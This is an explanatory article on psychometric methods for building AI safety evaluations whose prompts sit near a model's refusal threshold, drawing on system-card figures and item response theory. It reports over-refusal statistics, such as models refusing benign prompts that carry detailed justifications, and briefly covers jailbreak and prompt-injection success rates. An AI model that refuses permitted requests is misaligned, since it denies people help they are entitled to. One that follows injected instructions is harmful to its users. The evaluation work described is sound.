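# Choosing Test Prompts Near the Refusal Threshold in AI Safety Evaluations

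## Refusal and misuse tests that no longer separate models

Large language models receive some requests they should decline and many more that only sound alarming. Before releasing a model, its developer tests it on long lists of both kinds of prompt, counts the acceptable responses and publishes the percentages in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Outside researchers use public benchmarks to compare models from different developers. Developers and researchers use the percentages to help judge whether a model is fit to release, whether a new version is safer than the old one, and how attacks and defences compare.

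A list of prompts can separate models only if they respond to it differently. Evaluators can make sure they do by building the test mostly from prompts near the refusal threshold, where a given model is close to switching between refusing and complying. This method comes from psychometrics, the measurement of people's abilities and traits with tests, where questions that everyone gets right are a familiar problem. AI safety evaluators now have the same problem on a large scale, because recent models handle almost every prompt on many of the older lists correctly.

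### Kinds of test

A refusal test consists of harmful requests, and a model scores well by not helping, which need not mean refusing outright. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models towards "safe-completions", answers that are as helpful as the company's safety policy permits. Such a model may explain a subject in general terms but leave out dangerous details. OpenAI therefore scored its models on whether their output broke policy, whatever form it took.

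An over-refusal test uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about the signs of an overdose, and counts a refusal as a failure. Developers run it alongside tests that use harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would get full marks on those tests while being useless. In either kind of test, the safe response is the one the test rewards, which is declining to assist with a harmful request or answering a harmless one.

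Misuse-capability tests instead measure how much a model could contribute to harm if it did help. The biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that correlates with the ability to make biological weapons. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of six safety benchmarks, counted correct answers to these questions as unsafe responses. Developers also have private tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test of 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, with a median expert's score for comparison.

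### Items, judges and attack success rates

An item, the psychometric term for the unit of a test, here means one test prompt together with the rule for scoring the response. The definition includes the rule because the same prompt can be easy under one rule and hard under another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes responses that refused an explicit request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic's grading is deliberately conservative, so it counted these responses as failures. A more lenient rule would have passed many of them and made the model look safer, even though its behavior was the same.

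The judge that applies the rule may be a person or a simple program, but at this scale it is usually another language model. How much of a conversation the judge scores also varies. In its standard tests, OpenAI scores only the last response, but in its simulated conversations about mental health it scores every message from the model.

An attack is a technique for getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. To test one, evaluators apply it to a set of harmful requests and have the judge mark each response. They report the attack success rate, which is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of requests. An attack that gets harmful responses to 30 of 200 requests has a success rate of 15%.

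An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance on all *n*. If each attempt worked independently with probability *p*, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed within 15 attempts about 14% of the time. Attempts against the same model are seldom fully independent, so evaluators measure the rate at each budget directly. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the company's system cards, reports such rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The chance of a success within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5.

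### Two meanings of "threshold"

Discussions of these tests use the word "threshold" for two things that have little to do with each other.

The refusal threshold is a property of the model. Harmful requests can be ordered from blunt demands that almost any model declines to requests whose purpose is so well disguised that most models comply. A given model will nearly always respond safely at the easy end and seldom at the hard end. Its refusal threshold is the point in between where it is as likely to respond safely as unsafely.

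Both training and instructions can move the refusal threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make its "refusal boundary" more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic tested four models with and without the system prompt, or standing instructions, that they receive on claude.ai. Without the prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. With it, those figures rose to 99.53% and 0.34%. Both figures also rose for the other three models, as would be expected if the prompt had shifted the refusal threshold. Harmful and benign requests need separate scales because the same change improved the models' scores on the first and worsened them on the second.

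The other meaning is the pass mark, the line an evaluator sets between acceptable and unacceptable results. An evaluator might require that a model help with no more than 1% of a list of harmful requests. Some of the most consequential pass marks are defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI assigns a "High" level of biological capability to any model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

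The evaluator's choice of threshold can determine whether a model passes. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, all the models OpenAI compared beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on the virology questions, but all fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54% on a separate test about repairing laboratory protocols. Neither score is an official pass mark, but readers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they treated as the standard.

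A model can easily pass a refusal test while its refusal threshold remains unknown. If every prompt is a blunt demand, a score of 99.9% shows only that the model refuses nearly all such demands, and its threshold could be close to them or very far away.

### Floor and ceiling effects

The invented example below has three models and ten harmful requests. S stands for a safe response and U for an unsafe one.

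| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | 80% |
| B | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | 70% |
| C | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | U | 60% |

All three models respond safely to prompts 1 to 6 and unsafely to prompts 9 and 10, so only prompts 7 and 8 distinguish them. An evaluator who used only those two prompts would get the same ranking from a fifth of the responses, with scores of 100%, 50% and 0%.

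Suppose the evaluator adds ninety more prompts as easy as prompt 1. The scores become 98%, 97% and 96%. The models haven't changed, but the gap between best and worst has shrunk from twenty percentage points to two, and most readers would call it a tie. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top of the range and information about differences is lost. Adding ninety prompts as hard as prompt 10 instead would produce a floor effect, the same loss at the bottom of the range. A test is saturated when its scores bunch at either end.

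Error bars do not always show how uncertain a result is. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI cautioned that its usual method can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, especially when a model almost always or almost never succeeds on a problem and there are few attempts.

Easy prompts cannot rank models that all pass them, but they are worth keeping because they can catch a model that has got worse. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic described its basic single-turn tests, which have one request and one response, as nearly saturated but still helpful for spotting clear regressions. Early in that model's training, the company noticed too many refusals of harmless prompts, traced them to prompts containing images, and reduced them through further training.

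### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI has published scores on both a saturated test and its replacement. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent scored a perfect 1.000 in six of the eight categories of OpenAI's standard disallowed-content set, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes in safety, and that it would soon stop publishing it. A month later, in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI repeated the announcement and said that noise explained the small differences between GPT-5's thinking model and its predecessor o3 on the old set's personal-data prompts.

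The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on real use, most with several turns. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and o3 had performed at parity on the standard set. On the new set, ChatGPT agent scored between 0.803 and 0.989 across eleven categories and o3 between 0.672 and 0.925. ChatGPT agent was ahead in every category, by as much as 14.5 percentage points for threatening hate speech. The new set shows a difference between the models that the standard set did not show, but the two sets differ in format as well as difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of harder prompts.

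OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company built the test set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This keeps scores away from the maximum, but it biases comparisons with the models whose failures supplied the prompts. OpenAI also warns that the resulting error rates do not describe average traffic.

In May 2026, scores on the set were still below the maximum. The table shows the share of responses that the judge did not find unsafe, as reported by OpenAI, for four successive Instant models, newest first.

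| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.959 | 0.921 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.907 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Hate | 0.827 | 0.904 | 0.852 | 0.923 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.936 | 0.836 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.867 | 0.766 | 0.844 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.932 |
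| Sexual content involving minors | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.924 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored below GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories. A test near its ceiling could easily have hidden such declines, but only those for gore and sexual content were statistically significant. Even the 7.7-point decline for hate was not, so a test can be hard enough and still have too few prompts to settle a comparison.

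Some of OpenAI's other replacement tests have also saturated. Its simulated conversations about mental health were meant for areas where earlier tests had saturated, yet three of the four Instant models scored 0.999 or 1.000 on them. On a test of prompt injection through connected services, the score rose from 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant and then stayed there. OpenAI dropped that test and a similar one for search and function calls from the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026 because recent models had saturated them. In the same card, it reported a score of 99.99% for Astra on a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. But Production Benchmarks remained in use more than a year after their introduction.

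### Anthropic's harder prompts

Anthropic tried a different approach, which only partly worked. Its basic set had 6,000 handwritten prompts, which it ran in seven languages. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic generated another 140,000 by machine, all in English, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 policy areas. It then made these more difficult by rewriting the harmful requests to be less explicit about their purpose and adding academic framing and elaborate justifications to the benign ones.

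| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: basic set | Harder set | Refusals of benign requests: basic set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.18% | 0.68% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.28% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.40% | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 98.62% | 0.26% | 6.01% |

The harder harmful set had saturated by the time Anthropic published it. The highest and lowest scores were only 0.88 percentage points apart, compared with 1.74 on the basic set, and Sonnet 4.5 did better on the harder prompts. Language accounts for part of that, but compared with the English results alone, three of the models still lost only 0.2 to 0.4 points and Opus 4.6 gained 0.07. Opus 4.5's lead of a tenth of a point over Opus 4.6 was statistically significant because there were so many prompts, but Anthropic's reviewers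 read the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety between the two.

The harder benign set separated models, but only the older ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of its prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01%, while Opus 4.6, the newest of the four, refused 0.04%. The ranking also changed, with Sonnet 4.5 going from the fewest refusals on the basic set to the most on the harder one. Anthropic's explanation was that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed justification as a possible pretext, while Opus 4.6 focused on the information the user wanted. Rewriting the prompts had apparently introduced a new kind of difficulty that affected some models much more than others, rather than just adding more of the old kind.

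Both outcomes suggest that an author's sense of what makes a prompt difficult is a poor predictor of which prompts a model will handle badly. OpenAI built its set from observed failures, and scores on it still had room to improve. Anthropic started from a plausible theory of difficulty, and its models safely handled more than 98% of the resulting 70,000 harmful requests.

Anthropic has updated its prompts since the results in the table, so its more recent figures are not directly comparable. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported harmless response rates of 94.67% to 97.09% without a system prompt, which leaves later models some room to improve. On claude.ai the rates were already 98.54% to 99.54%. Refusal rates for benign requests without a system prompt were between 0% and 0.59%, which also leaves little room. Results on a narrower test of election-related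 requests were even closer to the limit. Anthropic reported that Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the 300 legitimate ones, equivalent to one request.

Models still differ on longer and more complicated tasks. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that models without a system prompt behaved appropriately throughout in 54% to 69% of cases, though with margins of error of 9 to 14 points. Anthropic also tested models as coding agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only replying. In that setting, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5.

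Misuse-capability tests also saturate, and on these tests high scores are the worrying ones. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, because it saturated. On a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245, so even a much more capable successor could succeed in at most five more.

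### Matching the prompt to the model

Some public benchmarks show the same pattern. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team set, which contains 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people. On HarmBench, which consists of 400 direct harmful requests, 19 models did. No model scored above 0.95 on three of the other benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. Whether a test has saturated therefore depends on which models are tested, and a list that is useless for comparing this year's leading models may still separate smaller or older ones quite well.

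Examiners of people address this problem by matching the difficulty of the questions to the people taking the test. A spelling test can't rank professional editors if it uses only three-letter words, or six-year-olds if it uses only rare medical terms, though each test might work well for the other group. A question is most useful when the person answering it has a fair chance of getting it either right or wrong, because only then is the examiner unsure of the result beforehand. Psychometricians measure this usefulness as item information and use it to choose questions.

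Spagliardi and colleagues apply the idea to safety tests. Only prompts on which models disagree help much in ranking them. The best next prompt matches the current estimate of the model's ability and sharply separates safer models from less safe ones. In a refusal test, that means a prompt close to the refusal threshold of the model being tested.

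## Why a prompt near the threshold carries the most information

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, explains each answer on a test by the person's ability and the question's properties. It places people and questions on one scale, so that the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* traces a more flexible version to Frederic Lord's work of 1952. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, replaced Lord's normal curve with the logistic function, which has almost the same shape and is easier to work with. Lord's 1980 textbook, *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems*, is still a standard reference, and recent studies of AI safety benchmarks cite it.

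### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

In Rasch's one-parameter model, the probability of a safe response is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. For a refusal prompt, θ is the language model's ability, meaning its general tendency to respond safely on this kind of test, and b is the prompt's difficulty, which is low for a blunt demand and high for a well-disguised request. When θ equals b, the probability of a safe response, P, is 0.5, and the prompt lies at the model's refusal threshold. A model responds safely 73% of the time when its ability is one logit above the prompt's difficulty, 88% at two logits, and 98% at four.

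The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination sets how steeply P rises around the threshold, where the slope is a/4. Take two language models, one a logit below a prompt's difficulty and the other a logit above it. If a is 0.5, their chances of responding safely are 38% and 62%. If a is 2, they are 12% and 88%. A prompt with low discrimination gets responses that depend mostly on something other than ability, such as an odd phrase or a scoring rule that the judge applies inconsistently. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the low-discrimination questions in capability benchmarks had wrong answer keys or other labelling errors. (Older texts often multiply a by 1.7 to mimic the normal curve, so their discrimination values are not directly comparable with newer ones.)

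Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether to include a discrimination parameter for each item. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* argues for leaving it out, because the same reasoning would justify a sensitivity parameter for each person, with no clear place to stop adding more. Birnbaum supported including it with data from five language tests taken by 3,805 people, in which the correlation between single items and the total score varied at least five times as much as sampling error could explain.

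Safety prompts also vary in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these models to eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. The one-parameter model still scored better on seven of them under BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty when a benchmark has hundreds of items and only about 170 models have answered them. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that anyone estimating a and b from data will find it hard to measure a single prompt's discrimination precisely.

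Birnbaum defined P as the chance that a randomly chosen test taker of a given ability succeeds. A language model running with its randomness turned off, as in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, may refuse a particular prompt every time even when P is 0.5. A P of 0.5 then means that about half of all models with that ability would respond safely to the prompt, or that this model would respond safely to about half of a large collection of prompts at that difficulty.

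### From one response to a standard error

Suppose an evaluator knows a and b for each prompt and wants to estimate a new model's ability, θ. A response is more useful when the probability of a safe response changes quickly with ability, and less useful when the score varies more by chance. Birnbaum defined information as the squared slope of the expected score divided by the variance of the score, which accounts for both effects.

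- The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P).
- The variance of a response scored 1 or 0 is P(1 − P).
- Item information is therefore I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so an item gives the most information about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The item's information at that point is a²/4.

Information from separate items adds up, provided that the responses are independent once ability is fixed. Psychometricians call this condition local independence. The standard error of the ability estimate, when there are enough items, is approximately

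SE = 1 / √(ΣI).

Ten rewordings of one request would break the independence condition, because a model that complies with one would probably comply with the rest. Counting them as ten separate items in the sum would make the standard error too small.

The table shows how information falls as prompts move away from the threshold, with a set to 1. It falls equally on the hard and easy sides, so a prompt with a P of 0.02 gives as much information as one with a P of 0.98.

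| Chance of a safe response | Distance from threshold (logits) | Information per prompt | Standard error from 100 prompts | Prompts needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.0196 | 0.71 | 1,276 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 2,525 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 3.16 | 25,025 |

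A prompt that a model handles safely 98% of the time gives about one-thirteenth as much information as one it handles safely 50% of the time. But a prompt it handles safely 80% of the time still gives nearly two-thirds of the maximum, so an evaluator who misjudges difficulty by about one logit still gets most of the information.

A score near 50% gives a more precise estimate of ability than a score near the ceiling, even though the percentage itself is less certain. This is because the score responds much more to changes in ability near 50%. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points at 0.50 and only 1.4 points at 0.98. But the score changes at a rate of 25 points per logit of ability at 0.50 and about 2 points per logit at 0.98. Dividing the standard error by this rate gives the same errors in ability as before, 0.20 and 0.71 logits.

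### Sharp prompts and blunt ones

Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it gives at the threshold. An item with a = 2 gives 1.0 at the threshold, while an item with a = 1 gives 0.25. One logit from the threshold, where the model responds safely 88% of the time, the a = 2 item still gives 0.42. It gives more information than the a = 1 item does at the threshold until it is about 1.3 logits away. An evaluator who picked prompts only because models pass them half the time would therefore miss some of the most informative prompts and include some that give almost no information.

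But a sharp prompt's information falls off faster with distance from the threshold. Two logits away, the prompt with a = 2 gives 0.07, compared with 0.105 for one with a = 1. Sharp prompts therefore suit an evaluator who already knows roughly where a model's threshold lies, and blunter ones are safer when the evaluator has little idea.

The gain from choosing prompts this way depends on the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues measured the spread of item discrimination in each of their benchmarks by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. The ratio ranged from 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts, to 0.97 for the biology part of WMDP. In the benchmarks with the widest spread, most items gave very little information at the middle of the models' ability range, and a few supplied most of it.

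### The same idea in older fields

Experimenters looked for thresholds this way long before language models existed. A classic procedure in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, is the staircase. The experimenter makes a tone quieter each time the listener hears it and louder each time the listener misses it, so the trials collect around the faintest level the listener can hear. According to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, a later method called QUEST chooses each stimulus at the current best estimate of the threshold, and researchers then extended it to estimate the curve's slope too.

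Toxicologists do something similar when they give different doses of a substance to groups of animals and count the deaths. The dose that kills half the animals corresponds to b. Birnbaum noted that biologists were already using the same normal and logistic curves for these experiments, and related models had appeared in genetics and in the inspection of factory parts.

Evaluators can't set a prompt's difficulty directly, the way an experimenter sets a dose or a volume. Anthropic's attempt to write harder harmful requests showed that an author's guess about difficulty can be far off. Evaluators have to learn how difficult a prompt is from other models' responses before they can place it near any model's threshold.

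Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, explain that the best design for an experiment of this kind depends on the parameters it is meant to estimate, so experimenters need a rough idea of those parameters before they start. Statisticians deal with this by spreading the first trials over a range of plausible values, or by updating the design as results come in.

### When 50% is the wrong target

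The 50% rule holds if no model passes an item by luck, the evaluator wants to estimate only θ, and there is only one model to test. If any of these conditions fails, the best target is no longer 50%.

**Guessing.** A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the answer. Birnbaum's three-parameter model allows for this by adding a floor, c, to the chance of a correct answer:

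P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Applying his definition of information to this curve gives I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / [(1 − c)²P], which is greatest when P = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4. With four options and blind guessing, c is 0.25, and the most informative question is one the model answers correctly about 68% of the time. Guessing makes every question less informative. With a = 1, the maximum falls from 0.25 to 0.155, and a question the model answers correctly 50% of the time gives only 0.111.

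On the biology part of WMDP, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so the most informative four-option questions are those to which the model gives a "safe" response only about 32% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues used the two-parameter model, which makes no allowance for guessing, for their multiple-choice benchmarks. Van der Linden criticises this practice in general and argues that even a rough value above zero for the guessing parameter, c, would be easier to defend.

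Open-ended refusal tests have no answer options to guess from, but a lenient judge can raise scores much as guessing does. If the judge passes 10% of the responses it should fail, even the least safe model will score about 10%, and the best target pass rate rises from 50% to about 59%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found some sign of such a floor on HarmBench, the only one of their eight benchmarks where adding a third parameter improved the fit by AIC, and suggested judge leniency as a plausible cause. BIC did not favour the extra parameter on any of the eight, so the evidence is weak, and 50% remains a sensible target for most refusal benchmarks.

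Sometimes an evaluator wants to estimate the slope of the curve as well as its midpoint, to learn how abruptly a model stops refusing as prompts get harder. Prompts at the midpoint don't reveal the slope, because steep and shallow curves with the same midpoint all pass through 50% there. Prompts far from the midpoint don't reveal it either, because the probability of refusal there is close to 0 or 1 on almost any curve.

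A common compromise is the D-optimal design, which minimises the joint uncertainty about both parameters. For two groups of prompts placed at equal distances from the midpoint, this design maximises the distance multiplied by P(1 − P). *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) gives the solution as 1.5434 logits on either side, so half the prompts should have a P of about 0.18 and the other half about 0.82. The midpoint estimate is less precise as a result, with its standard error rising from 0.20 to 0.26 logits for 100 prompts and a = 1. The same reasoning applies when the evaluator instead uses models of known ability to estimate a prompt's discrimination.

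With prompts at only two difficulties, an evaluator still cannot check whether the logistic curve is the right shape. Atkinson and Woods point out that this is true of all designs with only as many points as parameters. A test with every prompt at the threshold is even worse for this purpose. Some easy and hard prompts are therefore worth including to check the curve, even though they add little to the estimate of θ.

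No single difficulty level suits a test of several models whose abilities are far apart. Hofmann and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a language model that improved steadily over 50 stages of training. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end.

Whether a fixed set of prompts needs a spread of difficulty depends on how far apart the models' thresholds are. Suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts with a = 1 for testing two models, and can place them all halfway between the two thresholds or half at each threshold. If the thresholds are two logits apart, the halfway set is slightly better, with a standard error of 0.23 for each model compared with 0.24 for the divided set. At six logits apart, the halfway set gives 0.47 and the divided set gives 0.28. A company comparing successive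 versions of one model can therefore probably use a narrow set, but a public leaderboard that covers both small open models and the latest commercial ones needs a spread.

### What ability means near the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can distinguish between models even when their scores cluster near the top. Their clearest example is the Anthropic Red Team set, where the 67 models that scored above 0.95 had estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differed by nearly five units in estimated ability.

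The set has 1,000 items, so the scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean about 43 unsafe responses and one. The models almost certainly differ, but the ordinary percentages are enough to show this, since the gap of 4.2 points is more than six times its standard error. Most of the apparent gain in resolution comes from a change of scale. The scores correspond to odds of about 22 to 1 and 999 to 1, which are 3.8 logits apart before anyone has fitted a model to the items. The logit scale is useful because a fall from 43 failures to one matters more than the percentages might suggest, but it stretches the uncertainty along with the difference.

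The number of failures limits how precisely θ can be estimated. When a is 1, an item's information P(1 − P) can't exceed 1 − P, the chance of an unsafe response. The total information therefore can't exceed the expected number of unsafe responses, which at the best-fitting θ equals the number observed. With 43 failures the standard error is at least 0.15 logits, and with one failure it is at least 1.0. Two models with one failure and three failures on equally difficult prompts would be 1.1 logits apart, with a standard error of about 1.2 on the difference.

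Fitting a more elaborate statistical model adds little to the raw score. In the one-parameter model, the number of safe responses contains all the information the test provides about θ, so AI models that tie on a fixed set of prompts also get the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, Birnbaum showed that the estimate depends instead on the sum of the discriminations of the prompts passed. Tied AI models can then get different estimates, but only if they failed different prompts. If each failed just one, their order depends entirely on the estimated discriminations of those two prompts. In practice the order hardly changes. Across the six benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between ability and raw score.

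The top estimates also depend on a prior, an assumption about likely abilities that the researchers make before seeing the responses. Without one, a model that never fails has no finite estimate, because a higher θ always fits its perfect record better. Spagliardi and colleagues used a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their estimate of θ is the value that satisfies

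θ = Σ a(x − P),

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Suppose that the model with a single failure is the one at 6.06, and that every item has a = 1. The right-hand side is then the expected number of unsafe responses minus one. For the equation to hold, the fitted curve must predict about seven unsafe responses from a model that gave one. The prior has pulled the estimate down that far, and a wider prior would have left it higher.

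With the prior in that example, turning the one failure into a pass would raise the estimate by only about 0.13, if the model's chance of failing each prompt is small. The estimate then depends largely on a bell curve under which fewer than one model in a billion should have an ability above 6. Without a prior, the same change would make the estimate infinite, so it depends on one response, which a single error by the judge could have produced. Neither is a good basis for saying how much safer this model is than others near the top. Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook includes Birnbaum's chapter, similarly advised discounting people's extreme test scores somewhat, because extreme errors probably contributed to them.

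If a model responds safely to one kind of prompt 99.9% of the time, an evaluator would need about 25,000 such prompts to reduce the standard error to 0.20 logits, compared with 100 prompts at the model's threshold.

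## Measuring how difficult each prompt is

Evaluators calibrate prompts by giving them to many models and estimating each prompt's difficulty from the pattern of safe and unsafe responses. Calibration has six steps:

1. Choose a reference panel, the models whose responses will define the scale.
2. Collect one or more responses from each panel model to every candidate prompt.
3. Score the responses with the judge that the finished test will use.
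4. Drop the prompts that every model handles the same way.
5. Fit a logistic curve to each remaining prompt.
6. Check how well the curves predict responses that played no part in the fit.

The fit estimates the difficulties and the abilities from the same table of responses, and it can determine only the gaps between them. Adding one logit to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point, such as the panel's average ability. A difficulty of 1.2 from one panel therefore can't be compared with a 1.2 from another unless the two calibrations share models or prompts.

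### A large panel or many responses

Two research teams calibrated safety prompts in 2026 with nearly opposite designs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per prompt from each model in a large panel, with the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, set to zero. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, collected up to 40 responses per prompt from each of nine models, using random sampling. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers four categories, including harmful requests and over-refusal. For each category, they created 500 candidate prompts by combining plain requests with up to three changes meant to make them harder.

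| | Large-panel study | Dynamic Boundary Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Up to 192 open and proprietary chat models | 9 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters |
| Candidate prompts | 5,255 from eight published benchmarks | 500 for each of four categories |
| Responses per model to each prompt | 1 | Up to 40 |
| Total responses to each prompt | Up to 192 | Up to 360 |
| Reason for dropping a prompt | No variation between models, or no valid scores | No model with a pass rate between 20% and 80% |
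| Prompts kept | 5,067 | 293 harmful requests, 299 over-refusal prompts |
| Fitted curve | Two-parameter | One-parameter |

Wang and colleagues chose nine models, the smallest panel that covered four model families and a wide enough range of ability at a reasonable cost. Even with nine models, the full design called for 180,000 responses per category. They included at most three models from any family and left out two further models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so that one training recipe would not dominate. The larger panel gets its variety from its size, but its 192 models are not independent of one another. Alibaba supplied 36 of them, and some models in the panel are dated snapshots of others. Near-copies tend to fail the same prompts, so each adds less to a calibration than an independent model would.

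The rules for dropping prompts also differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues need only prompts on which models disagree, while Wang and colleagues want prompts that an individual model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. Suppose five of nine models always refuse a request and the other four always comply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would keep that prompt, and their fit would probably give it a high discrimination. Wang and colleagues would drop it because each model always responds the same way, even though the prompt separates the panel cleanly.

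A rule that only requires models to disagree on a prompt removes few prompts when the panel is large. It kept all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, so at least one model must have failed each of them. If only one of 192 models fails a prompt, the estimate of its difficulty depends heavily on that single response.

To avoid collecting all 40 responses for prompts they would later drop, Wang and colleagues first collected 14 from each model and stopped if every model had either passed all 14 or failed all 14. A model with a true pass rate of 20%, the edge of their range, would fail all 14 only 4.4% of the time. This reduced the number of responses collected for harmful requests by about 12%.

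### What repeated responses add

One response per prompt is not enough, because a model can respond to the same prompt in different ways. Larsen (2025) tested this in *The Instability of Safety* with 876 direct harmful requests and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across all 20 responses, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Among the five responses at temperature 1, 13% to 24% of prompts did, and even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did.

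Temperature 0 removes deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts. The judge also adds variation. It gave conflicting verdicts on nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar variation when they collected responses from the same models again. The typical model's scores changed on 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer, which uses a trained classifier as its judge, and on 25% in TruthfulQA, whose judge measures similarity to reference answers. When a judge applies a sharp cut-off to a similarity score, a small change in wording can change the result.

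Larsen's results also depend on how the judge treats partial help. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts had inconsistent results. Counting partial help as unsafe reduced that share to 17.8%, and counting partial help as safe reduced it to 11.4%. The inconsistency was concentrated in certain topics. If a prompt is called unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 responses have the same label, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm.

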